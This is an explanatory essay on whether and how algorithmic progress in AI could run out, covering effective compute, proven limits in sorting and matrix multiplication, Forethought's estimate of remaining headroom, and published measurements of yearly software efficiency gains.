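# Limits to algorithmic progress in AI, in principle and in practice

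## What does it mean for algorithmic progress to run out?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement in the methods of building AI systems that reduces the computing power needed for a given capability. A developer who wants a more capable system can train it with more computing power, which requires more chips, electricity and money, or look for methods that get more out of the same chips. One example of algorithmic progress is the field's move from the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older neural network design, to the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

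The supply of chips clearly has limits. It is harder to say whether and when better methods will run out, and people who argue about this often mean different things by "running out". The answer matters for forecasts because AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI, so better software could speed up the search for still better software even with a fixed stock of chips. How far AI could advance on those chips depends on how much room for improvement remains. The speed of that advance depends on whether each gain helps research enough to make up for the effort of finding the next one. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill therefore treat how far progress could go and whether it accelerates as separate questions in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*.

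### Algorithms, software and effective compute

Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations. A large training run might take 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose a new method reaches the same result with a tenth of the compute. A developer who used to train a model with 10^25 FLOP can now build an equally good one with 10^24 FLOP, or keep using 10^25 FLOP and get a better model, one that would have taken 10^26 FLOP under the old method. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, describes both ways of viewing the gain and defines effective compute as actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. Here the gain is ten, so 10^25 FLOP of actual compute amounts to 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. Gains multiply, so a further method that needs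 a third of the compute would bring the total gain to thirty. Over long periods it is easier to count gains in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because these add up.

The two readings are equivalent only if the method reduces compute by the same factor at every scale. Some methods save more in large runs than in small ones, so no single number describes their savings. The readings also differ for distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The same post gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, which kept 97% of the original's capabilities for 3% of its compute budget. This saving of more than thirtyfold does not give the developer thirty times the effective compute at the frontier, because somebody has to train the large model first.

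The term "algorithmic progress" also covers much that is not about algorithms. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* groups better algorithms with better data and better training techniques, and notes that the resulting efficiency gains are often called algorithmic progress. "Software progress" is a better name for this mixture because it covers everything except more computing power: algorithms, data, ways of running a model, and post-training, the further training that a model gets after its first long pass over text. When comparing estimates, it matters which of these each one includes. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, for instance, covers only the first pass, known as pre-training. Some economists also use "effective compute" in a different sense. In Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it means the research labour that AI systems supply when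 they run on a fixed stock of chips.

Researchers can measure algorithmic progress by choosing a fixed capability and tracking how much less compute it takes to reach over time. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes how Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. They rebuilt 15 popular models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, had fallen by a factor of 44, which means effective compute had doubled every 16 months. For language, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that the time needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 a year.

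*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises the worry that what counts as the same capability depends on which test one picks. The choice of scale can also decide whether progress seems to slow, or to have an end at all. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that chess programs improve roughly linearly on the usual Elo rating, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Likewise, a system that approaches 100% reliability is nearing a ceiling, but its average time between failures grows without limit. Measuring the FLOP needed to reach a fixed result avoids part of this problem, because a tenfold saving is the same whichever capability scale one uses, but one still has to choose the result.

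### A ceiling, rising costs and a shortage

With progress measured this way, "algorithmic progress will run out" can mean at least three things:

- A ceiling exists: there is some best efficiency that no software could exceed on given hardware.
- Returns diminish: each further gain costs more effort than the last.
- A constraint binds: a shortage of some input sets the pace now, so that relieving it would speed progress up.

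People arguing about the limits of algorithmic progress easily confuse ceilings, constraints that can be relieved, and diminishing returns. The essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* holds that every feedback loop eventually meets a limiting factor, "at which point diminishing returns set in". Its examples include smartphone sales, which grew until the market was full, and chips, whose capabilities depend on the manufacturing process. A full market is a ceiling, but engineers can relieve a manufacturing constraint by building a better process. The essay's claim may well be true of both kinds of limit, but it doesn't establish whether AI is near either, and diminishing returns can set in long before any limiting factor appears.

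Algorithmic progress must have some ceiling, for the almost trivial reason that a training run has to perform at least one operation. The compute needed for a 10^25 FLOP run therefore cannot fall by more than a factor of 10^25. The interesting question is how far away the ceiling is. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write that the returns to research must eventually fall because AI progress will meet computational and physical limits, but that it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then. Knowing that a ceiling exists is therefore not enough to predict when returns will diminish.

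Two toy curves show how different the claims can be. Both start at an efficiency of 1, with researchers putting in the same effort every year. On the first curve, efficiency grows tenfold a year until it reaches a ceiling of 10^12. On the second, efficiency equals 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of total effort, which starts at one unit and grows by one unit a year.

| Years of steady effort | Tenfold gains up to a ceiling | Gains that follow the logarithm of effort |
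|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1 million | 1.8 |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 2.1 |
| 99 | 1 trillion | 3 |
| 999 | 1 trillion | 4 |

On the curve with a ceiling, efficiency grows for twelve years without slowing, then stops growing. On the logarithmic curve, growth slows from the beginning, with efficiency improving by 30% in the first year, 14% in the second and about 8% in the third. This curve has no ceiling, so efficiency can pass any level given enough effort, but after a thousand years it has only reached 4. The curve with the ceiling is therefore the better one for anyone who wants capable AI soon.

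The numbers in the first curve are rough, but both come from published sources. Twelve orders of magnitude is an estimate of how much software can still improve. Tenfold a year is the Epoch AI newsletter post's best guess at the current pace of software progress, including improvements in data and post-training. The post gives its writer's own view, not the institute's, and its 80% interval runs from 2 to 50 times a year. Twelve orders of magnitude would take about forty years at 2 times a year and about seven years at 50 times a year.

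Real growth would be unlikely to stop abruptly. Ord describes the standard smoother version, the logistic curve, in which a term that slows growth starts out tiny and comes to dominate near the ceiling. If the ceiling is a trillion, the growth rate has fallen by only a tenth when efficiency reaches 100 billion, eleven of the twelve orders of magnitude to the ceiling. An observer with noisy data might not have noticed any slowdown by then, so steady past growth is poor evidence that the ceiling is far away. The slowdown would be visible earlier on other curves. For example, if the yearly gain shrank in proportion to the orders of magnitude remaining, the pace would have halved after six of the twelve.

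A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, considers a machine that designs its own successors but whose rate of improvement grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence at time T then grows like T times the logarithm of T, barely faster than a straight line, with no explosion and no ceiling. The post calls this sort of diminishing return very plausible for machine design, by analogy with chess, but acknowledges that the answer is unknown. In standard growth models, too, diminishing returns alone never halt progress. Ord cautions that this is a by-product of the simple formula economists use, and that slightly more flexible equations level off easily. The models illustrate that progress can keep getting harder without reaching a ceiling, but they are not evidence that software lacks one.

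Even if each gain takes more work than the last, progress may not be slowing in calendar time. For example, one tenfold gain might take 100 researcher-years, the next 200 and the one after that 400. If the workforce grows from 100 people to 400 and then to 1,600, and they can all work in parallel without duplicating each other's work, the gains take a year, six months and three months. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the point that further improvements can require more work even while progress accelerates, and cites the finding of Bloom and colleagues that research effort has risen across many industries while its productivity has fallen. The toy curves assumed constant effort, but AI developers have increased theirs, so progress today can be fast even if the work needed for each gain is rising steeply.

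A binding constraint is whatever limits the current pace of progress, which may be neither the ceiling nor the difficulty of finding ideas. Suppose a laboratory has fifty untested ideas, each of which would double efficiency, but only enough spare computers to test one a month. It gets twelve doublings a year, and with twice the computers it would get twenty-four. Computers limit its pace even if the ceiling is remote and the last idea is as easy to find as the first. In the third year of the first toy curve, the ceiling has no influence on the pace, so something the curve doesn't show must explain why efficiency grows tenfold a year and not a hundredfold.

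More of any input would nearly always help, so in a loose sense some input always limits progress. The claim that progress is limited becomes informative when it names the input and predicts that more of it would speed progress up. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, whether a shortage of one input can hold back progress depends on how far the other inputs can substitute for it. A shortage of computers will not slow clever researchers much if they can learn from small experiments what they used to learn from large ones, but if they cannot, hiring more of them will not help much.

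### Slowing down long before the ceiling

Eventual limits and limits that bind in practice therefore require different evidence. Physics and comparisons with the human brain may help locate the ceiling, but they are of little use in predicting next year's progress. For example, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* is a rough research note published in March 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The note is the source of the figure of twelve orders of magnitude, and it generally suggests that there is a great deal of room for progress. But it acknowledges that "progress could slow long before effective physical limits are reached", possibly because of diminishing returns, regulation or other factors. It focuses on physical limits rather than human constraints because physical limits are easier to analyse.

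That is a fair division of labour, but it means that the twelve orders of magnitude are an estimate of how much software could improve if nothing else limited it, not a forecast. A distant ceiling removes only one reason to expect progress to stop. Chan and colleagues list diminishing returns alongside limited compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time. If the ceiling were nearby, however, no amount of money, talent or computing power could make software much more efficient on the same hardware.

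Practical limits can also restrict how quickly capability rises, which Ord distinguishes from limits on how high it can go. His favoured example of a speed limit is the length of the cycle in which one AI system helps build the next. Frontier training runs can last three months or more. If developers could never shorten that cycle, and each cycle multiplied efficiency by the same factor, efficiency would grow exponentially at a steady rate, and the speed limit alone would never end that growth.

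## How far could algorithms improve in principle?

Algorithmic progress on fixed hardware has a ceiling because the hardware can run only finitely many programs. A computer with a thousand bits of memory can hold at most 2^1000 different programs, and a data centre can hold far more, but still a finite number. If every program takes the same test with the same time limit, at least one must get a score that no other can beat. Once that program has been found, only better hardware can raise the score.

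The ceiling is low for weak hardware. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) points out that no software could give a basic calculator the cognitive performance of a top human expert. For a large data centre, the counting argument does very little to locate the ceiling. It holds whether today's best training methods are within 1% of the optimum or some undiscovered method is a trillion times more efficient. Testing every program is impossible, since there are up to 2^1000 programs of just 1,000 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Locating a ceiling requires a proof that every possible program for the task, including those nobody has thought of, needs at least a certain number of steps.

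### Limits that mathematicians have proved

Mathematicians have proved a lower limit on the number of comparisons needed to sort a list by comparing pairs of items. A list of n items can start in n! different orders (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n), and the program has to tell these orders apart. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. In the worst case, the program needs at least log2(n!) comparisons, or about 18.5 million for a million items. Mergesort, which merges short sorted lists into longer ones, never needs more than about 19 million. Bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, can need 500 billion. Mergesort therefore reduces the worst-case number of comparisons by a factor of about 26,000, and no other comparison-based method can reduce it by more than another 2.5%.

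The essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* treats sorting as a guide to what will happen in AI. It fairly describes the largest gains in sorting as coming early, between bubble sort in 1956 and quicksort in 1959, with only slightly better methods found since. But those gains slowed because good methods soon came close to a proven minimum amount of work, and nobody has proved a minimum anywhere near the amount of computation now used to train an AI system. The minimum for sorting also applies only to programs that compare pairs of items. Radix sort, which puts numbers into bins digit by digit, makes no comparisons and can beat that minimum on suitable lists.

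Matrix multiplication is more relevant to AI, because neural networks spend most of their computation on it. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the schoolbook way to multiply two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. To multiply larger matrices, one cuts each into four blocks, applies Strassen's method as if the blocks were single numbers, and uses the same method again whenever two blocks must be multiplied. The number of multiplications then grows as n^log2(7), or about n^2.807.

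This exponent cannot go below 2, because the answer has n² entries and any method has to produce each of them. Alman, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication*, note that nobody has proved the exponent must be higher than 2, and that many researchers optimistically conjecture that 2 is achievable. The minimum number of multiplications is unknown even for three-by-three matrices, though for two-by-two matrices it is seven.

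Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes 8^12 multiplications with the schoolbook method and 7^12, about a fifth as many, with Strassen's. The exponent is 12 because 4,096 is 2^12, so halving the blocks twelve times reduces them to single numbers.

| | Exponent | Count for n = 4,096 | Multiple of n² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook multiplications | 3 | 68.7 billion | 4,096 |
| Strassen's multiplications | 2.807 | 13.8 billion | 825 |
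| Proven floor | 2 | 16.8 million | 1 |

To multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, Strassen's method needs about a fifth as many multiplications as the schoolbook method, but that is still about 800 times n², where n is 4,096. The true minimum could be anywhere between n² and Strassen's count. Mathematicians have worked on this problem for more than half a century, and it is far simpler to state than "train a capable AI system", yet the proven lower bound doesn't settle whether better methods could save a few per cent or a factor of hundreds.

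Counting only multiplications also overstates the advantage of Strassen's method, which replaces multiplications with additions. His original scheme uses 18 block additions per round, compared with four for the schoolbook method. With both kinds of operation included, the full twelve rounds take about 97 billion operations, against 137 billion for the schoolbook method, a saving of only 30%. Switching to the schoolbook method once the blocks are 16 by 16 reduces the total to about 55 billion.

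### A record that stood almost still for decades

The history of the exponent is a reason not to treat a slowdown as a sign that the limit is near. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had brought it down to 2.3755 by 1990. In August 2026 the record was 2.371177, which Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) reached with the help of machine learning in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. If the exponent were all that mattered, those 36 years of work would have reduced the computation needed for n = 4,096 by less than 4%. Three other mathematicians had proved that a broad version of the approach behind all these records could never get the exponent below 2.3078.

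In September and October 2026, OpenAI released proofs that the matrix multiplication exponent is at most 2.258 and then at most 9/4 (2.25). *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) attributes the improvement to one new technique. Methods in this field start from a calculation that takes little computation and contains many small matrix products that share variables. The older approach, the laser method, discards products until those that remain share no variables. The new technique keeps products that share one set of variables and combines them into a single larger product with almost no extra computation. Li shows that applying it once to an object Strassen studied in the 1980s lowers the bound from 2.479 to 2.322, which is lower than any bound the laser method had produced since then.

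The 2.3078 barrier is a theorem about one approach to the problem, and a better approach got below it. The new approach has its own barrier. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) proves that the ingredients of the 9/4 proof cannot give anything below 9/4, however one combines them. That paper and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) also extend the 9/4 result beyond the complex numbers, so support for it doesn't come from OpenAI alone.

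In the discussion under *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, its author remarks that convolutional neural networks date from the 1980s and that it would be surprising if forty years of work had missed a huge improvement. However, the matrix multiplication record shows that a well-studied field can miss a large theoretical improvement for about that long. This is only one case, and the improvement has no practical use so far.

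Nobody runs the methods with the best exponents because an exponent describes only how the number of operations grows with matrix size. It ignores the constant that multiplies the count, which is enormous for these methods. A method that took a trillion times n^2.25 operations, for example, would overtake Strassen's only for matrices with more than 10^21 rows, which no computer could store. OpenAI's proof does not supply a method to run. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the AI-generated mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026, classes the argument as non-constructive and notes that it gives "no competitive finite matrix size". *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) has since given a constructive proof, but an explicit method can still have an enormous constant. Some programs do use Strassen's method on large matrices, but even there rounding errors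 and extra data movement reduce its advantage.

The limits of matrix multiplication cap only one source of progress. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, a method that reached the floor of n² operations would need 4,096 times less computation than the schoolbook method, or 3.6 orders of magnitude less. A better learning algorithm can reach the same capability with fewer or smaller multiplications, as the transformer did, and no known theorem usefully limits that reduction.

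### Irreducible loss

Language models do have one limit that looks like a ceiling. Developers train them to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and measure their errors with a number, the loss. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula to the losses of many models, now known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants the researchers fitted to the data. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, but E, the irreducible loss, stays the same. It represents the unpredictability of the text itself, just as no amount of computing power will let anyone predict a fair coin's tosses better than half the time.

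Irreducible loss, E, limits how accurate a model's predictions can be, but not how efficiently training can reach a given accuracy. Suppose E is 1.7 and two training methods both reach a loss of 1.8, one with 10^25 FLOP and the other with 10^20. The second method is 100,000 times more efficient, though E is the same for both. A developer could therefore know E exactly without knowing whether the more efficient method exists.

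A model with a loss close to E can still have much to learn. Most words in a mathematical proof are easy to guess from grammar and common phrasing, and only a few depend on following the argument, so a model that learned to follow it would improve its average loss only slightly. Much of post-training also rewards models for completing tasks, so its success depends on task performance rather than loss on ordinary text.

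### Forethought's estimate

No theorem establishes how far algorithms could improve, so Forethought estimated this by comparing AI training with learning in the human brain. It first estimated how much more efficiently a person learns than an AI system does, and then how much more efficient a learner could be than a person. The starting point is the first AI system that can fully automate AI research, so the result is how much improvement would still be possible when that system arrives.

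In the first step, Forethought assumes that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP, which is what a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second would perform in thirty years, or roughly a billion seconds. It also assumes that developers train the AI system with 10^28 FLOP and that the trained system matches a human expert per unit of computation. Human learning is then four orders of magnitude more efficient than the AI system's training. Because both figures are uncertain, Forethought widens this to between two and six orders of magnitude.

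The second step lists ways to improve on the brain. Three concern the material people learn from:

- People learn from very little data. The brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, but takes in only about 10^9 data points if one counts one per second for thirty years. The Chinchilla results suggest about 20 tokens for each parameter, which for the brain would be two million times as much data as it gets. A smaller network costs less to train on each data point, so a much smaller network with much more data might match the brain for 4 to 5 orders of magnitude less compute.
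- Little of what people take in is relevant to their eventual expertise. A machine-learning expert spends at most eight hours a day on focused study of the field, and probably far less over a lifetime.
- Even the relevant material could be much better. People learn faster from outstanding teachers, and AI systems might write still better lessons, including demonstrations of superhuman work.

The other four concern the brain and how people work together. The brain transmits signals slowly, cannot use the same connection strengths in several places, and adjusts each synapse using only local information. Some people learn far better than others, so combining the best variations might produce a better learner than any living person. The genome has at most about 10^9 bits, which limits how complex the brain's learning algorithm can be. Finally, people must coordinate through language, whereas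 copies of an AI system could exchange internal states directly.

Forethought gives each gain a range, and the last row combines them:

| Possible gain over human learning | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| More data | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| More relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
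| Combining the best human variations | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| All together | about 7,000 to 90 trillion | 4 to 14 |

The authors thought 14 was extremely high and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they cut the top of the range to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude from the first step gives a total of 6 to 16.

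The figure of twelve orders of magnitude comes from a variant of this calculation. In a March 2025 research note, Forethought started from GPT-6, then hypothetical. It assumed that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which implied a training run of 10^29 FLOP, five orders of magnitude more than the figure for the brain. It then added the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude from the other calculation, for a total of 9 to 15 and a midpoint of 12. The two totals share the same figure for the brain and the same list of gains, and differ mainly in their guess about one training run, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

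### Testing the estimate

That guess can be checked against existing models. Published estimates put the training of xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is 500 times the figure for a human lifetime, or 2.7 orders of magnitude more, whereas Forethought assumed a gap of four or five. Using 2.7 in the calculations and changing nothing else lowers the paper's total from 6–16 to roughly 5–15, and the note's from 9–15 to roughly 7–13.

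The lower figure isn't necessarily the better one, because Grok 4 cannot fully automate AI research. If current methods would need 10^28 FLOP to produce a system that can, the gap for that capability is four orders of magnitude. But developers will keep improving their methods before they build such a system. If they build it with 10^26 FLOP, they will already have used up two of the four orders of magnitude, leaving two for afterwards. The size of the first step depends on how good methods are when the system arrives, which nobody knows.

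It is harder to say whether the brain is a fair comparison. A commenter on *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that people learn from far fewer examples than language models do, which proves that better algorithms are possible. The author concedes that the section on algorithms is the essay's weakest, but replies that a baby's brain is not a blank slate. Evolution may have done most of the training in advance, so a lifetime of learning is more like fine-tuning a model that has already been trained.

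The size of the genome limits the force of this reply. The genome has at most 10^9 bits for 10^14 synapses, or one bit for every hundred thousand synapses, so it cannot store the strength of each connection. It could still store an excellent learning algorithm and a rough wiring plan. Evolution needed a very long search to find them, but that does not affect the ceiling, which depends on the best software that could exist and not on how hard it is to find.

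A more serious problem is that brains and chips work differently. The figure of 10^15 floating-point operations per second for the brain is a conversion rather than a measurement, and it could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. Evolution also developed the brain's hardware and its learning algorithm together. Forethought acknowledges that AI developers could not do the same during a burst of progress on a fixed stock of chips, so better software alone may not achieve some of the brain's efficiency.

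The list of gains has problems too. The estimate for more data has the widest range, and it applies a rule about transformers trained on text to a brain learning over a lifetime. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a data point. Forethought counts one per second, but a second of sight and sound contains much more information than one token. Counting it as a hundred tokens would bring the brain much closer to the recommended ratio. Forethought acknowledges that the brain may follow a quite different rule, so its range for this gain starts at a factor of only ten.

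Several of the gains overlap, as the paper suggests they might. A developer who selects excellent lessons has already removed most of the irrelevant material, so relevance and quality are partly the same gain. Both are also hard to combine with greater quantity, because nobody has a million lifetimes' worth of outstanding teaching. The paper's example of a physical constraint, that synapses learn only from nearby information, is a limitation of the brain's learning algorithm, which is already listed separately. Combining the best human variations would presumably improve that algorithm as well. Better coordination helps a team of trained systems work together, but it hardly reduces the resources needed to train one of them.

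Cutting the top of the range from 14 to 10 orders of magnitude was a judgement, for which the paper gives no calculation. This lowered the middle from 9 to 7, a factor of a hundred, and left the bottom at 4. But if two gains are really one, the low estimate also counts it twice. Merging relevance with quality, and the constraints on learning with the learning algorithm, would lower the bottom by about one order of magnitude. On the other hand, Forethought's note points out that the calculation covers only training, and that other kinds of software improvement would add somewhat to the total.

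Most of the possible improvement at the top of the range comes from data. The three gains from data make up 2 to 8.5 of the original 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, and the other four gains make up 2 to 5.5. The smaller range is the better estimate of how far algorithms alone could surpass human learning, though the gain from more data is also partly algorithmic, since it involves choosing a smaller network. Good data may also take a great deal of computing power to produce, a possibility Forethought mentions but doesn't subtract from its estimate.

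The paper says its estimate of the distance to the ceiling involves "a fair amount of guesswork" and calls it especially uncertain among the inputs to its simulation of AI progress. It also gives a reason for scepticism, which is that the gains it proposes are much larger than any researchers have observed. The largest example in the paper is a hundredfold improvement, over three years, in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2, and even the bottom of the proposed range is ten thousand times larger than that.

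The estimate still suggests that today's training methods are unlikely to be close to the limit. If the figure for the brain is roughly right, these methods are probably at least a hundred times less efficient than the brain, and it would be a strange coincidence if the brain, with its slow signals and few years of study, were itself close to the best possible learner. The estimate is much less useful for judging whether efficiency could improve by five orders of magnitude or fifteen.

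### Cheaper training or greater capability

Forethought's paper states explicitly that its orders of magnitude measure how much more capability developers could get from a fixed amount of compute, not how much less compute they would need for a fixed capability. The two are easy to confuse because a tenfold efficiency gain normally allows either.

The midpoint of the paper's range is an improvement of eleven orders of magnitude. With that gain, a training run of 10^28 FLOP would produce a system as good as current methods would produce with 10^39. Alternatively, if current methods need 10^28 FLOP to train a system that matches human experts, the same system could be trained with 10^17 FLOP, which one modern AI chip can perform in a few minutes. At the top of the range, sixteen orders of magnitude, training it would take 10^12 FLOP, or less than a second on an ordinary laptop.

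Better algorithms can't keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability forever, because a program has to at least produce its output. Multiplying two n×n matrices takes at least n² operations for the same reason, since the product has n² entries. If an expert-level system needs a trillion parameters and training has to set each of them at least once, that alone takes about 10^12 operations, before any spent on learning what the values should be. A smaller system might do the same work, but it would still have to take in and store everything an expert knows. A system trained with far more compute has no such fixed target, and its developers can keep using better methods to make it more capable.

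The room for improvement in capability is greater but harder to interpret. Nobody has trained a model with 10^39 FLOP or ever will with current methods, so the claim that a system is as good as one trained that way rests on extending today's scaling trends far beyond any observation. Returns may also diminish along those trends. If the part of a model's loss above the irreducible minimum halved with each hundredfold increase in effective compute, an increase of eleven orders of magnitude would cut it to about 2% of its starting value. That reduction might turn a competent system into a vastly superhuman one, or it might make little practical difference. The number of orders of magnitude to the ceiling cannot settle which, because it measures how far efficiency could rise, not what a developer would gain.

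## How fast have AI algorithms improved, and is the pace falling?

Published estimates of how fast AI methods improve range from less than twofold to tenfold a year. Over a decade, a 1.7-fold yearly improvement would multiply efficiency by about 200, and a tenfold one by ten billion. Researchers disagree partly because they measure progress differently and partly because they count different things as progress.

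### Two ways to measure the rate

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to track the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown did this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) and found a 44-fold fall between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. This threshold method needs no theory of how compute produces capability, but it assumes that the known model needing the least compute in each period shows what the methods of the time could do, even if nobody then was trying to minimize compute.

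The result also depends on the threshold. As Epoch AI pointed out in its study of image recognition, an easy threshold makes algorithmic progress look slow, because early models needed only a little more compute to reach it. A hard threshold makes algorithms look responsible for nearly all the progress, because early models might not have reached it with any amount of compute. Often only a few models are near a given threshold, and comparing just two can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI calculates that if that pace lasted a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

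The alternative is to fit one formula to many models. Anson Ho and others did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They took the Chinchilla formula for a model's loss and multiplied the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D by two efficiency factors:

L = E + A / (q_N N)^α + B / (q_D D)^β

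The factors q_N and q_D grow exponentially over time. When q_D doubles, models learn as much from one token as they previously did from two. The growth rates of the two factors determine the yearly saving in compute.

This approach uses every model in the data, so it doesn't depend on one threshold, but it makes stronger assumptions. It assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date, and that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. It also assumes a steady rate of progress, so the fitted rate cannot show whether progress has slowed.

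### Estimates from 1.7 to 10 times a year

The 2024 study found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction per year, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. Updating the data widened the interval to 2 to 22 months, or a 64-fold to 1.5-fold reduction per year, but left the central estimate unchanged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2- to 6-fold per year, also from a 2024 study.

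Most tests of AI systems become too easy within a year or two, which makes it hard to compare models over long periods. To address this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models. Epoch AI also uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. To isolate the effect of compute, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family differ in size but share algorithms and data.

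On average, ten times more compute raised the score by 0.39 points. Among the most capable models of each period, the score at a fixed amount of compute rose by about 0.30 points a year. A year of software progress therefore raised the score about as much as using six times more compute would have.

That figure depends on which family of models is used. Using the Llama 2 models gives about 4 times a year, and using the Llama 3.1 models gives about 20. The Llama 2 estimate is lower because compute helped those models more, which leaves less of the improvement to attribute to software. Including the uncertainty within each family widens the range to between 1 (no progress) and 50. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best software at each date, instead of the most capable ones, they got about 9 times a year.

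Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured an AI system's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. They too estimated the effect of compute from families of similar models. In their formula, time horizon grows with training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so any growth not due to compute must come from algorithms. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year, for which Epoch AI lists an interval of 2 to 40.

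*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) includes two further figures close to this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4× a year. A study of the falling prices of openly available models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, found about 3× a year.

None of these estimates fully accounts for post-training, because developers publish too little about the compute they use for it. The gains from post-training can be large. For example, early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought roughly a tenfold saving in compute on some science and mathematics tests. Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI newsletter post, includes post-training in his best guess of a tenfold improvement a year. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and warns that his guess might change from day to day.

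| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | – |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon, 2019–2025 | 3.5 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues | Score combining 38 tests | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | All training, with post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

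The figures increase down the table, but this is poor evidence that progress has sped up. The tests changed from images to text and then to broad sets of tasks, and the later rows include improvements in data and post-training that the earlier rows exclude.

### When laboratories differ

The 2024 study's assumption that laboratories have equally good methods is plainly false, as Ho now acknowledges. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) showed how it could distort the result. Suppose one laboratory has excellent methods and trains on a trillion tokens, while another has poor methods and needs ten trillion to reach the same loss. An analyst who assumes that their methods are equally good will conclude that ten times more data makes no difference. Models have improved greatly as datasets have grown, so an analyst who thinks data hardly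 matters will attribute nearly all of that improvement to better algorithms, and overestimate algorithmic progress.

The estimate can also be too low. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the analyst will credit data with some of the gains that came from the methods. Whitfill finds both patterns plausible. A company with strong engineers may be good at both algorithms and data collection, but a company that is already ahead because of its algorithms has less reason to pay for more data.

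He does find one sign that the 2024 estimate is too high. In experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the algorithms fixed, β, the exponent on data, is about 0.37. At that value, ten times more data cuts the data term of the loss by more than half. The 2024 study's β was about 0.04, which would cut it by only 9%. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so on a first pass it looks about nine times too high. If that applied to the whole estimate, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every six years rather than every eight months.

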